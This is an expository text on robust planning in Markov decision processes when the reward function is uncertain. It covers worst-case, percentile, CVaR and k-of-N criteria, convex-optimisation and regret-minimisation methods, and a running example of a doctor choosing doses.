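Suppose the planner in the first table is sure only that $r_1$ has probability at least 0.3 and that $r_1$ and $r_2$ together have probability at least 0.8. Action *a* then scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × (−20) = 2, while *b* scores 4 and *c* scores 2. The planner therefore chooses *b*, even though *a* had the highest mean under the original belief.

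Since returns are linear in the rewards, the sum on the right equals the worst case over a single set of reward functions. This set contains every weighted average of one reward function from each $\mathcal{R}_i$, with weights $\lambda_i-\lambda_{i-1}$. Xu and Mannor prove a more general version that also allows uncertain transitions, and conclude that a planner can find the best policy in polynomial time under mild technical conditions. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) observes that nested sets suit beliefs with a single peak better than beliefs with several, and that they cannot use information about means or variances.

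Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, start from means and variances instead. They require the percentile guarantee to hold for every belief with a given mean vector and covariance matrix. The objective keeps the form that Delage and Mannor found for Gaussian rewards, but the multiplier becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}.$$

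This comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which says that no distribution can fall $k$ or more standard deviations below its mean with probability greater than $1/(1+k^2)$. Setting this bound equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $k$ gives the formula. For a 90% guarantee the multiplier is 3 instead of 1.28. The problem is still a second-order cone programme, so the extra protection costs little computation, but it can change the decision completely:

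| What the planner uses | 90% guarantee of *a* | 90% guarantee of *b* | 90% guarantee of *c* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact belief | 6 | 5 | 2 | *a* |
| Mean and variance, assuming a Gaussian | −5.7 | 2.6 | 2 | *b* |
| Mean and variance only | −20.6 | 0 | 2 | *c* |

In the last row, *a* scores below its actual worst case of −20, because a planner who knows only the mean and variance cannot rule out lower returns.

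Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, measure how far the true belief may be from a reference belief. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move the reward functions of one belief to turn it into the other. If the true belief lies within distance $\theta$ of the reference, the worst mean return is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\mu^{\top}r\big]-\theta\,\|\mu\|_{*},$$

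where $\|\mu\|_*$ is a measure of the size of $\mu$ that depends on how the planner measures distance between reward functions. With ordinary Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of $\mu$, which is greater when the visits are concentrated on a few state-action pairs. For a single decision, it is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and about 0.71 if it tosses a coin between two. Distrust of the belief thus gives even a planner who maximises the mean a reason to spread its visits. If the planner instead measures distance by the largest change in any one reward, $\|\mu\|_*$ is the total of the visit frequencies. That total is the same for every policy, so the penalty lowers all scores equally and has no effect on the plan.

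Ruan and colleagues show that, under the percentile criterion, allowing for an uncertain belief about the reward is equivalent to trusting a reference belief and demanding a stricter percentile. This holds for a suitable distance between beliefs and a reference belief from a family that includes the Gaussian.

### How conservative a criterion should be

Critics usually object that the worst case ignores likelihood. If $r_3$ had a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten, *c* would still have the best worst case, and the agent would almost certainly receive 2 when it could have had 6 or 10. The criterion may also fail to distinguish between policies. If the set included a fourth reward function under which every action returned −30, all three actions would have the same worst case. Minimax regret avoids this second problem by comparing each return with the best achievable under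 the same reward function.

A planner can be less pessimistic than the full worst case without assigning probabilities to the possible rewards. The "lightning does not strike twice" model of Mannor, Mebel and Xu limits how many states may have parameters that differ from their expected values. If an agent visits three states once each and the reward in any of them could be 5 lower than expected, the full worst case lowers the total by 15, but with a limit of one state the worst case lowers it by only 5. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) report that a planner can compute the best randomised policy efficiently in this model when only the rewards are uncertain. They show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even when only one reward at the end of the process may differ from its expected value.

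The percentile criterion accounts for likelihood but not for how bad the discarded outcomes are. Action *a* would keep its guarantee of 6 even if its return under $r_3$ fell from −20 to −2,000. Lobo and colleagues raise this objection and add that the criterion doesn't consider the mean, even to choose among policies with equal guarantees. A common way to compute a percentile guarantee is to build a set that contains the truth with probability $1-\epsilon$ and take the worst case over it, but the result can again be too cautious. Behzadian and colleagues give an example with unknown transitions in which two sets of almost equal volume both have 80% confidence. One guarantees a return of 0.16 and the other only −0.06, because the second extends further in the direction that lowers the policy's return.

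Lobo and colleagues prefer a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. In the first table, a weight of only 0.1 on CVaR over the worst 20% changes the choice from *a*, which scores 4.16, to *b*, which scores 4.30. They study unknown transitions, for which finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard even for the mean alone. When the transitions are known and only the rewards are unknown, both parts of the sum are concave in the visit frequencies, so that difficulty disappears.

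CVaR also has a weakness, because it depends on the tail of the belief, where data are least informative. Ruan and colleagues tested this on a single decision between two actions whose rewards followed a distribution with fatter tails than a Gaussian. One action was better by a fixed amount, and the decision maker had to identify it from 1,000 samples of each action's reward. As the tails grew fatter, estimates of the 10th percentile identified the better action much more often than estimates of CVaR at the 10% level. So ignoring the tail, as the percentile criterion does, is a defect when the belief is accurate but makes estimates more stable when the planner has to infer the belief from few data.

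That stability is limited when the belief consists of a few distinct reward functions. If the true probability of $r_3$ were 0.11 instead of 0.10, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the same proportion to each other as before, the 90% guarantee of *a* would fall from 6 to −20. The score of *b* under CVaR would fall only from 2.5 to 2.25, and CVaR would still select *b* until the probability exceeded 0.12, when it would switch to *c*. The mean would switch from *a* to *b* at about 0.14. A planner who cannot tell a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.15 therefore has little basis for relying on any of these choices, and would do better to use a set of beliefs or collect more information about the rewards before acting.

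## Computing robust policies by convex optimisation

Planners usually solve an MDP with a known reward function by working backwards. They find the best action for each state at the last step, calculate each state's value, and use those values to choose actions one step earlier. The obvious robust version assumes the worst possible rewards in each state at every step. This works for a rectangular reward set, but it can miss the best policy when one unknown affects the rewards of several states. Choosing all the visit frequencies at once avoids this problem. For the worst case and CVaR, this gives a convex optimisation problem, so any locally best policy is also best overall.

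### Why backward planning fails

In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent starts in state $s_0$ or $s_1$ and chooses between two actions. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts. The rewards depend on an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1:

| | Action $a_1$ | Action $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_0$ | $1-t$ | $-1$ |
| State $s_1$ | $0$ | $2t-1$ |

A backward planner treats each state separately. In $s_0$ it assumes $t=1$, the worst value for $a_1$, and still prefers $a_1$, which then earns 0 instead of −1. In $s_1$ it assumes $t=0$, so $a_2$ would earn −1 and $a_1$ is again better. It therefore takes $a_1$ in both states, which guarantees 0.

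Now suppose that the agent is equally likely to start in either state. If it takes $a_1$ with probability $x$ in $s_0$ and $y$ in $s_1$, its expected return is

$$\tfrac12\big[x(1-t)-(1-x)+(1-y)(2t-1)\big].$$

This is linear in $t$, so it is lowest at $t=0$ or $t=1$, and the guarantee is

$$\tfrac12\min\{\,2x-2+y,\;\; x-y\,\}.$$

Both terms grow with $x$, so the agent should always take $a_1$ in $s_0$. That leaves $\tfrac12\min\{y,\,1-y\}$, which is greatest at $y=\tfrac12$. The best policy therefore mixes the two actions equally in $s_1$ and guarantees 1/4. Its expected return is 1/4 for every $t$, because a higher $t$ lowers the agent's expected reward in $s_0$ by as much as it raises it in $s_1$.

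The backward planner rejects this policy because it scores the policy at −1/4. That score combines $t=1$ in $s_0$ with $t=0$ in $s_1$, although $t$ has only one value. Gadot and colleagues prove more generally that robust backward planning on a non-rectangular reward set gives the solution for the smallest rectangular set containing that set. The rectangular set can be much larger. For example, if an unknown with two possible values changes the rewards in 20 states, there are only two possible reward functions, but the rectangular set contains more than a million.

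In the two-visit problem, planning backwards loses less. It produces a policy that gives a fit patient the full dose with probability 1/3 at each visit and a frail patient the reduced dose. This policy guarantees 3.0, while the best policy guarantees 3.2.

### A plan the agent will want to change

Suppose the agent adopts the policy that guarantees 1/4 and reaches $s_1$. From there, mixing the two actions equally could have an expected return as low as −1/2, while $a_1$ is certain to earn 0. An agent that cares about the worst case will now prefer $a_1$. But if it always takes $a_1$ in $s_1$, its expected return from the start is $\tfrac12(1-t)$, and the guarantee falls to 0.

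The agent has learned nothing about $t$, since it was equally likely to start in $s_1$ whatever $t$ was. Its preference changed because it stopped counting what it would have earned in $s_0$, which was the reason for taking the risk in $s_1$. Similarly, the doctor's best plan gives a fit patient the full dose with probability 2/3 at the second visit, but a doctor who planned that visit afresh would choose 1/3.

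Which plan is better depends on whom the guarantee is for. If half of a large group of patients start in each state and the same $t$ applies to all of them, the gains in one half offset the losses in the other, and the planner should keep the original plan. A planner who wants the best guarantee for each patient, given that patient's starting state, should take $a_1$ in both states. A planner who maximises the mean doesn't face this conflict, because the average reward function is the same from every starting point. A planner who maximises the worst case has to decide on the starting distribution first and then stick to the resulting policy.

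### A linear programme over visit frequencies

When the reward set is a finite list $r_1,\dots,r_K$, Grand-Clément writes the whole problem as a linear programme, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. The variables are the visit frequencies $\mu(s,a)$ and a number $g$, the guarantee:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu,\,g}\quad & g\\
\text{subject to}\quad & g\le \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) && \text{for } i=1,\dots,K,\\
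& \sum_a \mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a) && \text{for every state } s',\\
& \mu(s,a)\ge 0 && \text{for every } s,a.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line of constraints keeps $g$ at or below the policy's expected return under every reward function, so maximising $g$ maximises the worst-case expected return. The second line contains the *flow constraints*, the balance equation from the proof for stationary policies. Together with the last line, they ensure that some policy has these frequencies. The starting distribution $p_0$ appears in the flow constraints, so the solution depends on where the agent starts.

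The planner then recovers the policy by dividing each frequency by the total for its state, as in the matching construction. With a finite horizon, each combination of state and time step again counts as a separate state, and $\gamma$ can equal 1.

In the doctor's problem, the solution has a frequency of 1 for the reduced dose at the first visit. At the second visit, the frequencies are 0.6 for "fit, full", 0.3 for "fit, reduced" and 0.1 for "frail, reduced". Dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives the probability of 2/3 for a fit patient. The expected returns are

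$$r_1:\ 1+0.6\times3+0.3\times1+0.1\times1=3.2,\qquad r_2:\ 2+0.6\times1+0.3\times2+0.1\times0=3.2.$$

The form of the programme explains why this policy randomises in only one situation. If the linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region. At a corner, the number of positive frequencies exceeds the number of visited states by at most $K-1$. Each visited state needs at least one action, so the policy can use at most $K-1$ additional actions to randomise. With two reward functions, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

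The doctor can also check that no policy guarantees more than 3.2. Take a belief of 1/3 in $r_1$ and 2/3 in $r_2$. Under this belief, "reduced first; then full if fit, reduced if frail" averages 3.8/3 + 2 × 2.9/3 = 3.2, "reduced dose at both visits" also averages 3.2, and no other policy averages more. Since a policy's worst case can't exceed its average, 3.2 is an upper limit on every guarantee. Grand-Clément shows that such a least favourable choice always exists when the reward set is convex and compact:

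$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal R}R(\pi,r)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,r).$$

The doctor's set of two reward functions isn't convex, and the right-hand side for that set is 3.8, the best return under $r_2$. Adding all the weighted averages of $r_1$ and $r_2$ makes the set convex and lowers the right-hand side to 3.2. This doesn't change any policy's worst case, because a policy's return is linear in the reward function and so is lowest at $r_1$ or $r_2$.

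### Reward sets with infinitely many members

A planner may know only that the rewards satisfy some inequalities, such as "this reward is between 2 and 4" or "these two rewards add up to at least 5". If there are finitely many linear inequalities and the set is bounded, the possible reward functions form a polytope. The worst case always occurs at one of its corners, so the planner could list the corners and use the programme above. But there may be far too many corners to list. In a problem with 9 states and 3 actions, separate upper and lower bounds on the 27 rewards take 54 inequalities and produce about 134 million corners.

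*Duality* avoids the list. If $\mathcal R=\{r: Ar\le b\}$, finding the worst reward function for fixed $\mu$ is itself a linear programme. It has a companion, the dual programme, with the same optimal value:

$$\min_{r}\{\mu^\top r:\ Ar\le b\}\;=\;\max_{w\ge0}\{-b^\top w:\ A^\top w=-\mu\}.$$

The vector $w$ has one entry per inequality. The original problem is a maximum over $\mu$ of a minimum over $r$, which a planner can't pass directly to a linear programming solver. Once the dual replaces the inner minimum, both steps are maximisations and the planner can combine them:

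$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal Q,\;w\ge0}\ -b^\top w\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^\top w=-\mu,$$

where $\mathcal Q$ is the set of non-negative $\mu$ that satisfy the flow constraints. The number of variables and constraints now grows with the number of inequalities instead of the number of corners.

The same step works for curved sets, such as ellipsoids. Grand-Clément requires that finitely many convex constraints describe the set and that minimising a linear function over it gives the same value as the dual problem. The result is a convex programme, though not necessarily a linear one. For other convex compact sets, the planner can use iterative methods that adjust the policy and the reward function in turn, if it can optimise over the reward set efficiently. None of these methods requires the set to be rectangular.

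### CVaR over sampled reward functions

A reward belief is often a set of samples, since inverse reinforcement learning usually generates possible reward functions one at a time. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) gave a linear programme for this case in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL). BROIL maximises a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, the objective that Lobo and colleagues favour for unknown transitions.

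Let $r_1,\dots,r_N$ be the sampled reward functions and $p_i$ their probabilities, usually $1/N$ each. The planner chooses the weight $\lambda$ on the mean and the fraction $q$ of the belief that counts as the tail. In the CVaR formula, the term $\max\{y-\mu^\top r_i,0\}$ is the amount by which the return under $r_i$ falls short of the cut-off $y$. It isn't linear, but a new variable $u_i$ for each shortfall solves the problem:

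$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu\in\mathcal Q,\;y,\;u}\quad & \lambda\sum_i p_i\,\mu^\top r_i+(1-\lambda)\Big(y-\frac1q\sum_i p_i\,u_i\Big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & u_i\ge y-\mu^\top r_i,\qquad u_i\ge0\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N.
\end{aligned}
$$

Larger values of $u_i$ lower the objective when $\lambda<1$, so at the optimum each one takes the smallest value the constraints allow, which is the shortfall. The planner recovers the policy by normalising $\mu$ as before. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

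As $\lambda$ increases, the best policy can stay the same over a range of values and then switch abruptly. Suppose the doctor considers $r_1$ and $r_2$ equally likely and sets $q=0.5$, so that CVaR equals the worse of the two returns. For every $\lambda$ below 2/3, the best policy is the randomised one that guarantees a return of 3.2, so choosing 0.2 or 0.5 gives the same policy. Between 2/3 and about 0.96, the best policy is "reduced first; then full if fit, reduced if frail", and above that it is "full if fit, reduced if frail".

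The first test in the 2020 paper concerns a machine with four states of wear. In each state the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior in which doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, with a longer tail as the machine ages. They set $q=0.01$, so CVaR depends on the worst 20 samples, and another draw of 2,000 could give a noticeably different estimate. With all the weight on the mean, the best policy never replaces anything. With all the weight on CVaR, it replaces parts with some probability in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Policies in between had slightly lower expected return than the first policy but much better CVaR.

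In their second test, Brown and colleagues had an agent infer rewards from one demonstration on a small grid of red and white cells. The demonstrator moved through white cells to the exit, but the demonstration didn't show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the resulting belief and set $q=0.05$. The policy that was best on average took the short cut. When they put all the weight on CVaR and measured each return relative to the demonstrator's, the policy avoided red cells entirely. With ordinary returns, it crossed one red cell, because white cells might also have negative rewards and a long detour would cross many of them.

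BROIL's policies did better on both the mean and CVaR than those of two earlier methods. One plans for the worst case relative to the demonstrator, and the other, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, imitates the demonstrator's average behaviour while staying as random as possible. This result shows that the earlier methods optimise different objectives, but it is weak evidence that BROIL would do better under the true rewards. The comparison scored every policy under the same belief about the rewards that BROIL had used in its optimisation, so no other policy could have achieved a higher value of BROIL's objective.

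### From linear programmes to policy gradients

A linear programme needs a list of states and their transition probabilities. A robot arm has a continuous range of positions, and its designer may have only a simulator. For such problems, Javed and colleagues developed a version of BROIL in 2021 that improves a policy in small steps:

1. Run the current policy and record some trajectories.
2. Score the trajectories under each sampled reward function to estimate its expected return $v_i$.
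3. Find the cut-off $y$ in the CVaR formula. The formula is piecewise linear in $y$, so it is enough to try each of the $v_i$.
4. Change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises a weighted sum of the returns, where the weight on $r_i$ is

$$p_i\left(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{q}\,\mathbf 1[v_i\le y]\right).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[v_i\le y]$ is 1 for reward functions in the tail and 0 for the rest. With $\lambda=0.8$ and $q=0.05$, a reward function in the tail has weight $4.8\,p_i$ and any other has weight $0.8\,p_i$, so training puts more emphasis on the reward functions for which the policy does badly. Step 2 needs more computation than ordinary training, but no extra trajectories.

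In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal beyond an area of uncertain ground. Crossing the area gave a bonus of 40 or 50 with a total probability of 0.7, nothing with probability 0.2, and a penalty of 40 or 500 with probability 0.05 each. The average gain was 5. Robots trained with a high $\lambda$ drove straight across, and those trained with a low $\lambda$ took a longer path around almost the whole area.

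Three further tests used beliefs that the agent had inferred from a few comparisons between demonstrations. One of the rival methods, Bayesian REX, used the same kind of belief but maximised the mean reward, so it gives the clearest view of what the robust objective adds:

| Test | Measure | Mean reward only | Mean and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
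| Robot collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden border | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |
| Robot arm | Steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. In the rubbish test, the robot had seen only three comparisons. Staying in the white central area tended to accompany good behaviour in the demonstrations, and the average reward function gave it about the same value as picking up rubbish, so a robot could score well on average by doing little. Some of the sampled reward functions gave staying in the white area a negative value, so a robust policy had to collect rubbish as well. In the robot-arm test, no demonstration entered the uncertain region, and the region's inferred value ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The average was slightly favourable, so the mean-maximising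 arm often went in.

In a third test, on the Atari game *Boxing*, the robust method scored 23.9 ± 13.5 and the next best method scored 1.7 ± 5.3. These results show that the choice of criterion can matter a lot when the belief comes from a handful of comparisons, but the evidence is limited. Javed and colleagues reported the rubbish and *Boxing* results for the best value of $\lambda$ they tried. They trained each method only three times on the arm and on *Boxing*, and the difference in steps at the target is small compared with its standard deviation.

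Unlike the linear programme, the policy-gradient version is also not guaranteed to find the best policy. The objective is concave in the visit frequencies but generally not in the parameters of a neural network, so training can stop at a poor solution. In the uncertain-ground test, the policy trained with $\lambda=0$ did worse on both the mean and CVaR than the one trained with $\lambda=0.2$. Since $\lambda=0$ puts all the weight on CVaR, an exact method could not have produced that result. Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is sudden jumps in the weights as reward functions enter and leave the tail.

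### Staying close to a nominal reward function

A planner may have one best guess at the reward function, $r_0$, and want protection against every reward function near it. Gadot and colleagues define "near" as $\|r-r_0\|_p\le\beta$, where the norm measures the errors in all states and actions together and $\beta$ is the radius of the set. This set isn't rectangular in general, because a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. Each policy nevertheless has a simple worst case. Write $r=r_0+e$, where $e$ is the error. Then

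$$
\begin{aligned}
\mu^\top r&=\mu^\top r_0+\mu^\top e\\
&\ge \mu^\top r_0-\|\mu\|_{p^*}\|e\|_p\;\ge\;\mu^\top r_0-\beta\,\|\mu\|_{p^*},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1{p^*}=1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first inequality is Hölder's, a standard bound on the product of two vectors. Some error within the radius makes both inequalities exact, so the last expression is the worst case. It equals the return under the best guess minus a penalty on the visit frequencies, the same form that Ruan and colleagues found for a planner who distrusts its belief. The type of penalty depends on how the planner measures errors:

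| How the planner measures errors | Most damaging error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all errors ($p=1$) | Lowers only the reward the agent collects most often | $\beta$ × largest visit frequency |
| Euclidean distance ($p=2$) | Lowers each reward in proportion to its visit frequency | $\beta$ × Euclidean length of $\mu$ |
| Largest single error ($p=\infty$) | Lowers every reward by $\beta$ | $\beta$ × total of all visit frequencies |

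The first two penalties are smaller when the agent spreads its visits. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between actions with nominal rewards of 10 and 9, and an adversary can shift the reward vector by a Euclidean distance of up to $\beta=2$. Always taking the first action guarantees an expected reward of 8. Taking it with probability 0.69 guarantees 8.18, because the adversary then has to divide this shift between two rewards.

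A rectangular set, by contrast, lets the reward in each state fall by $\beta$ separately. An agent that passes through 100 states once each, always taking the same action in a given state, has a penalty of $100\beta$ under the rectangular set but only $10\beta$ under one Euclidean ball of radius $\beta$. The penalty is smaller because the ball excludes the possibility that all 100 rewards are lower by $\beta$. To include that possibility, the planner would need a radius of $10\beta$, which would bring the penalty back to $100\beta$. A coupled set is therefore less cautious only if the planner has reason to believe that the rewards won't all be bad at once.

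The penalised return is concave in $\mu$, so a planner with a small, known MDP can maximise it by convex optimisation. For large problems, Gadot and colleagues use a policy gradient. They estimate the current policy's visit frequencies, compute the worst reward function for them, and improve the policy as if that function were the true one. Repeated backward planning doesn't work because any change in the policy also changes the penalty. Gadot and colleagues prove that, for $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the gap to the best robust return shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

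Their first experiment compared the two kinds of set on a small MDP with known transitions. They trained policies with various radii and tested each on 1,000 reward functions drawn from a Gaussian with correlated errors, which the planner didn't know about. The single ball gave a higher average over the worst 5% of draws, and its results depended less on choosing the right radius.

The second experiment used two simulated control tasks, a car that has to climb a hill and a four-legged robot. Both had a penalty zone, which Gadot and colleagues kept fixed during training and changed during testing. Over ten runs, their method outperformed the standard learning algorithm PPO when the zone differed greatly from the one in training. It also outperformed domain randomisation, which had more information because it trains on many variations of the reward function. But the method outperformed PPO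 on the unchanged reward function too. No robust policy can beat the best policy for that reward function, so PPO had not found the best policy. Some of the method's advantage elsewhere may therefore come from its own penalty term making training easier, which is the explanation the paper offers for the result on the unchanged reward function.

### A budget for bad rewards

A planner can limit the number of errors instead of their total size, as in the "lightning does not strike twice" model mentioned earlier. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, justify a limit of $D$ deviating states with a probability bound. For example, if each of 100 states deviates independently with probability 0.02, the bound implies that, with probability at least 0.95, at most six will deviate. A planner who accepts that risk can set $D=6$ instead of preparing for 100 deviations.

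Mannor and colleagues show that a planner can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain and it is easy to find the worst rewards for each state. To see how, suppose that the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ may fall by up to $d(s,a)$. If state $s$ deviates, the policy loses up to $\ell_s(\mu)=\sum_a\mu(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, and the adversary picks the $D$ states with the largest losses. There are more than a billion ways to choose six states out of 100, but a linear programme can find the sum of the largest losses without listing them:

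$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu\in\mathcal Q,\;\theta,\,v\ge0}\quad & \mu^\top r_0-D\,\theta-\sum_s v_s\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \theta+v_s\ge\ell_s(\mu)\qquad\text{for every state } s.
\end{aligned}
$$

At the solution, $\theta$ can be the $D$-th largest loss, and $v_s$ is the amount by which the loss in state $s$ exceeds it. The programme needs only one extra inequality per state.

### The price of forbidding randomisation

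All these methods may produce a randomised policy. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies the case where the policy must be deterministic. This restriction can eliminate the entire guaranteed reward. In the earlier one-off choice between two actions, only one of which gives a reward of 1, a coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, while either fixed choice guarantees 0.

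Finding the best deterministic policy can also be much harder than finding the best randomised one. Wu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard with only two periods and one final reward that may deviate. Their proof uses the problem of dividing $3n$ whole numbers into $n$ groups with equal sums:

1. In the first period, chance selects one of the numbers, with a probability proportional to its size.
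2. In the second period, the agent sees the number and assigns it to one of $n$ boxes.
3. Each box pays 1, except that the adversary may reduce the payment of one box to 0.

The adversary always picks the box that the agent is most likely to use, so the guarantee is 1 minus that box's probability. This is at most $1-1/n$, and a deterministic policy reaches it only if all the boxes are equally likely, so that the numbers in each box have the same sum. Finding the best deterministic policy therefore requires deciding whether an equal division exists, which is NP-hard. A randomised policy avoids this problem by ignoring the number and choosing a box at random.

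For example, let the numbers be 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, with two boxes. An equal division would put 12 in each box, but no selection of these numbers adds up to 12. The best deterministic policy puts 11 in one box and 13 in the other and guarantees 11/24, or about 0.46, whereas a coin toss guarantees 0.5.

A planner who needs a deterministic policy may settle for a good one instead of the best. For the two-period problem with one deviating reward, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best deterministic value. With more periods and deviations, they show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Small cases are still easy, and the doctor can compare all eight deterministic policies.

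If the objection is only to tossing coins during treatment, the doctor can keep the guarantee of 3.2 by drawing a deterministic policy at random before the first visit. If the doctor must use one fixed rule for every patient, the best guarantee is 2.9, and in larger problems the planner also has to solve the harder optimisation problem.

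## Computing robust policies by regret minimisation in a game

The linear programmes in the previous section use either a fixed list of reward functions or inequalities that describe the set. A planner that can sample reward functions from its belief can instead treat planning as a game against an imaginary adversary and improve its policy round by round. Chen and Bowling designed such a method for the k-of-N criterion, which scores a policy by its average return on the worst $k$ of $N$ draws.

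### The moves of the game

Chen and Bowling define the k-of-N game by these moves:

1. Chance draws $N$ models from the belief. Each model is a complete MDP, but if only the rewards are unknown, the models differ only in their reward functions.
2. The adversary looks at the $N$ models and keeps $k$ of them.
3. Chance picks one of those $k$, each with the same probability.
4. The agent acts in that model until the horizon. It sees the states, but it never learns which models chance drew, which ones the adversary kept or which one chance picked.
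5. The agent receives the total reward, and the adversary loses the same amount.

Suppose the doctor considers $r_1$ and $r_2$ equally likely and plays the 1-of-2 game. With probability 1/2, chance draws the same reward function twice and the adversary has no real choice. Otherwise the adversary can keep either one, and it does best to keep the one under which the doctor's policy has the lower return. The policy's score is therefore

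$$\tfrac14 R(\pi,r_1)+\tfrac14 R(\pi,r_2)+\tfrac12\min\{R(\pi,r_1),\,R(\pi,r_2)\}.$$

The policy "Full if fit, reduced if frail" has returns of 5.2 and 1.6 under the two reward functions and scores 2.5. The randomised policy that returns 3.2 under both scores 3.2, and no policy scores higher.

### Why an equilibrium policy is robust

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. One player's gain is the other's loss in this game, so an equilibrium policy for the agent earns the most against the adversary's best reply. The best reply to any policy is to keep the $k$ models on which that policy does worst. The policy's payoff against that reply is its k-of-N score, so the agent's equilibrium policies are exactly those that maximise the k-of-N criterion.

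In the doctor's game, the adversary's equilibrium strategy is to keep $r_1$ with probability 1/6 whenever the two draws differ, so the doctor faces $r_1$ with overall probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. This is the belief used earlier to check the linear programme, because no policy averages more than 3.2 under it. The doctor therefore can't improve on 3.2, and the adversary can't lower it, since the doctor's policy returns 3.2 under both reward functions.

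An algorithm usually finds only an approximate equilibrium, in which each player could gain at most a small amount $\epsilon$ by switching strategies. The agent's policy is then within $2\epsilon$ of the best k-of-N score, because another policy could do up to $\epsilon$ better against the adversary's current strategy, and the adversary could lower the score by up to $\epsilon$ with a better reply.

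### Regret matching

Chen and Bowling solve the game with a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method developed for large games with hidden information, such as poker. The method keeps a running total of the regret for each action at each decision point. A decision point is a situation as the agent sees it, which here means a state and a time step. On each iteration, an action's *regret* is the expected return from taking it at that point and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. Positive regret means the agent would have done better to take that action more often.

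*Regret matching* turns the totals into the next policy. If $G(s,a)$ is the total regret of action $a$ at decision point $s$ so far, the next policy takes $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max\{G(s,a),0\}}{\sum_b\max\{G(s,b),0\}}.$$

Actions with negative totals get probability zero. If no total is positive, the policy can choose uniformly at random.

One iteration of the algorithm has five steps:

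1. *Sample.* Draw $N$ models from the belief.
2. *Evaluate.* Compute the current policy's expected return on each.
3. *Sort.* Rank the models by that return and keep the lowest $k$.
4. *Pick.* Choose one of these $k$ at random.
5. *Update.* Compute the regret of every action under the chosen model, add it to the totals, and derive the next policy by regret matching.

Let the doctor start with equal chances of a full and a reduced dose at every decision point, and suppose the first iteration of the 1-of-2 game draws $r_1$ and $r_2$. The starting policy returns 4.0 under $r_1$ and 2.25 under $r_2$, so the algorithm keeps $r_2$ and computes these regrets:

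| Decision point | Full dose, then current policy | Reduced dose, then current policy | Current policy | Regret of full | Regret of reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, fit | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.25 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| Second visit, fit | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second visit, frail | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the reduced dose has positive regret, so the second policy always gives it. That policy returns 2.0 under $r_1$ and 3.8 under $r_2$. If the next iteration also draws one of each, $r_1$ is now the worse of the two. Under $r_1$, a full dose would have earned 2 more at each decision point, so the algorithm adds 2 to each total for the full dose and nothing to the others. The totals at the first visit become 1.05 for the full dose and 0.95 for the reduced one, so the third policy gives the full dose with probability 1.05/2 = 0.525. At the second visit, the same calculation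 gives probabilities of 0.75 for a fit patient and 0.25 for a frail one.

The three policies have 1-of-2 scores of 2.69, 2.45 and 2.73, so progress is uneven at first. The second policy is too strongly influenced by $r_2$ because it is based on only one draw, but each further draw changes the totals by a smaller proportion.

### Why the adversary needs no memory

In the usual form of CFR, both players learn, and only the average of their policies over all iterations approaches an equilibrium. Their current policies may cycle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors when each player keeps countering the other's latest strategy. This form is also impractical for the k-of-N game, because the adversary would need a separate decision for every possible sample of $N$ models, and there are infinitely many samples if the belief is continuous.

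Chen and Bowling therefore use CFR-BR, a variant by Michael Johanson and colleagues in which the adversary always plays the best reply instead of learning. The algorithm can find that reply just by evaluating and sorting the $N$ sampled models, so it stores nothing for the adversary.

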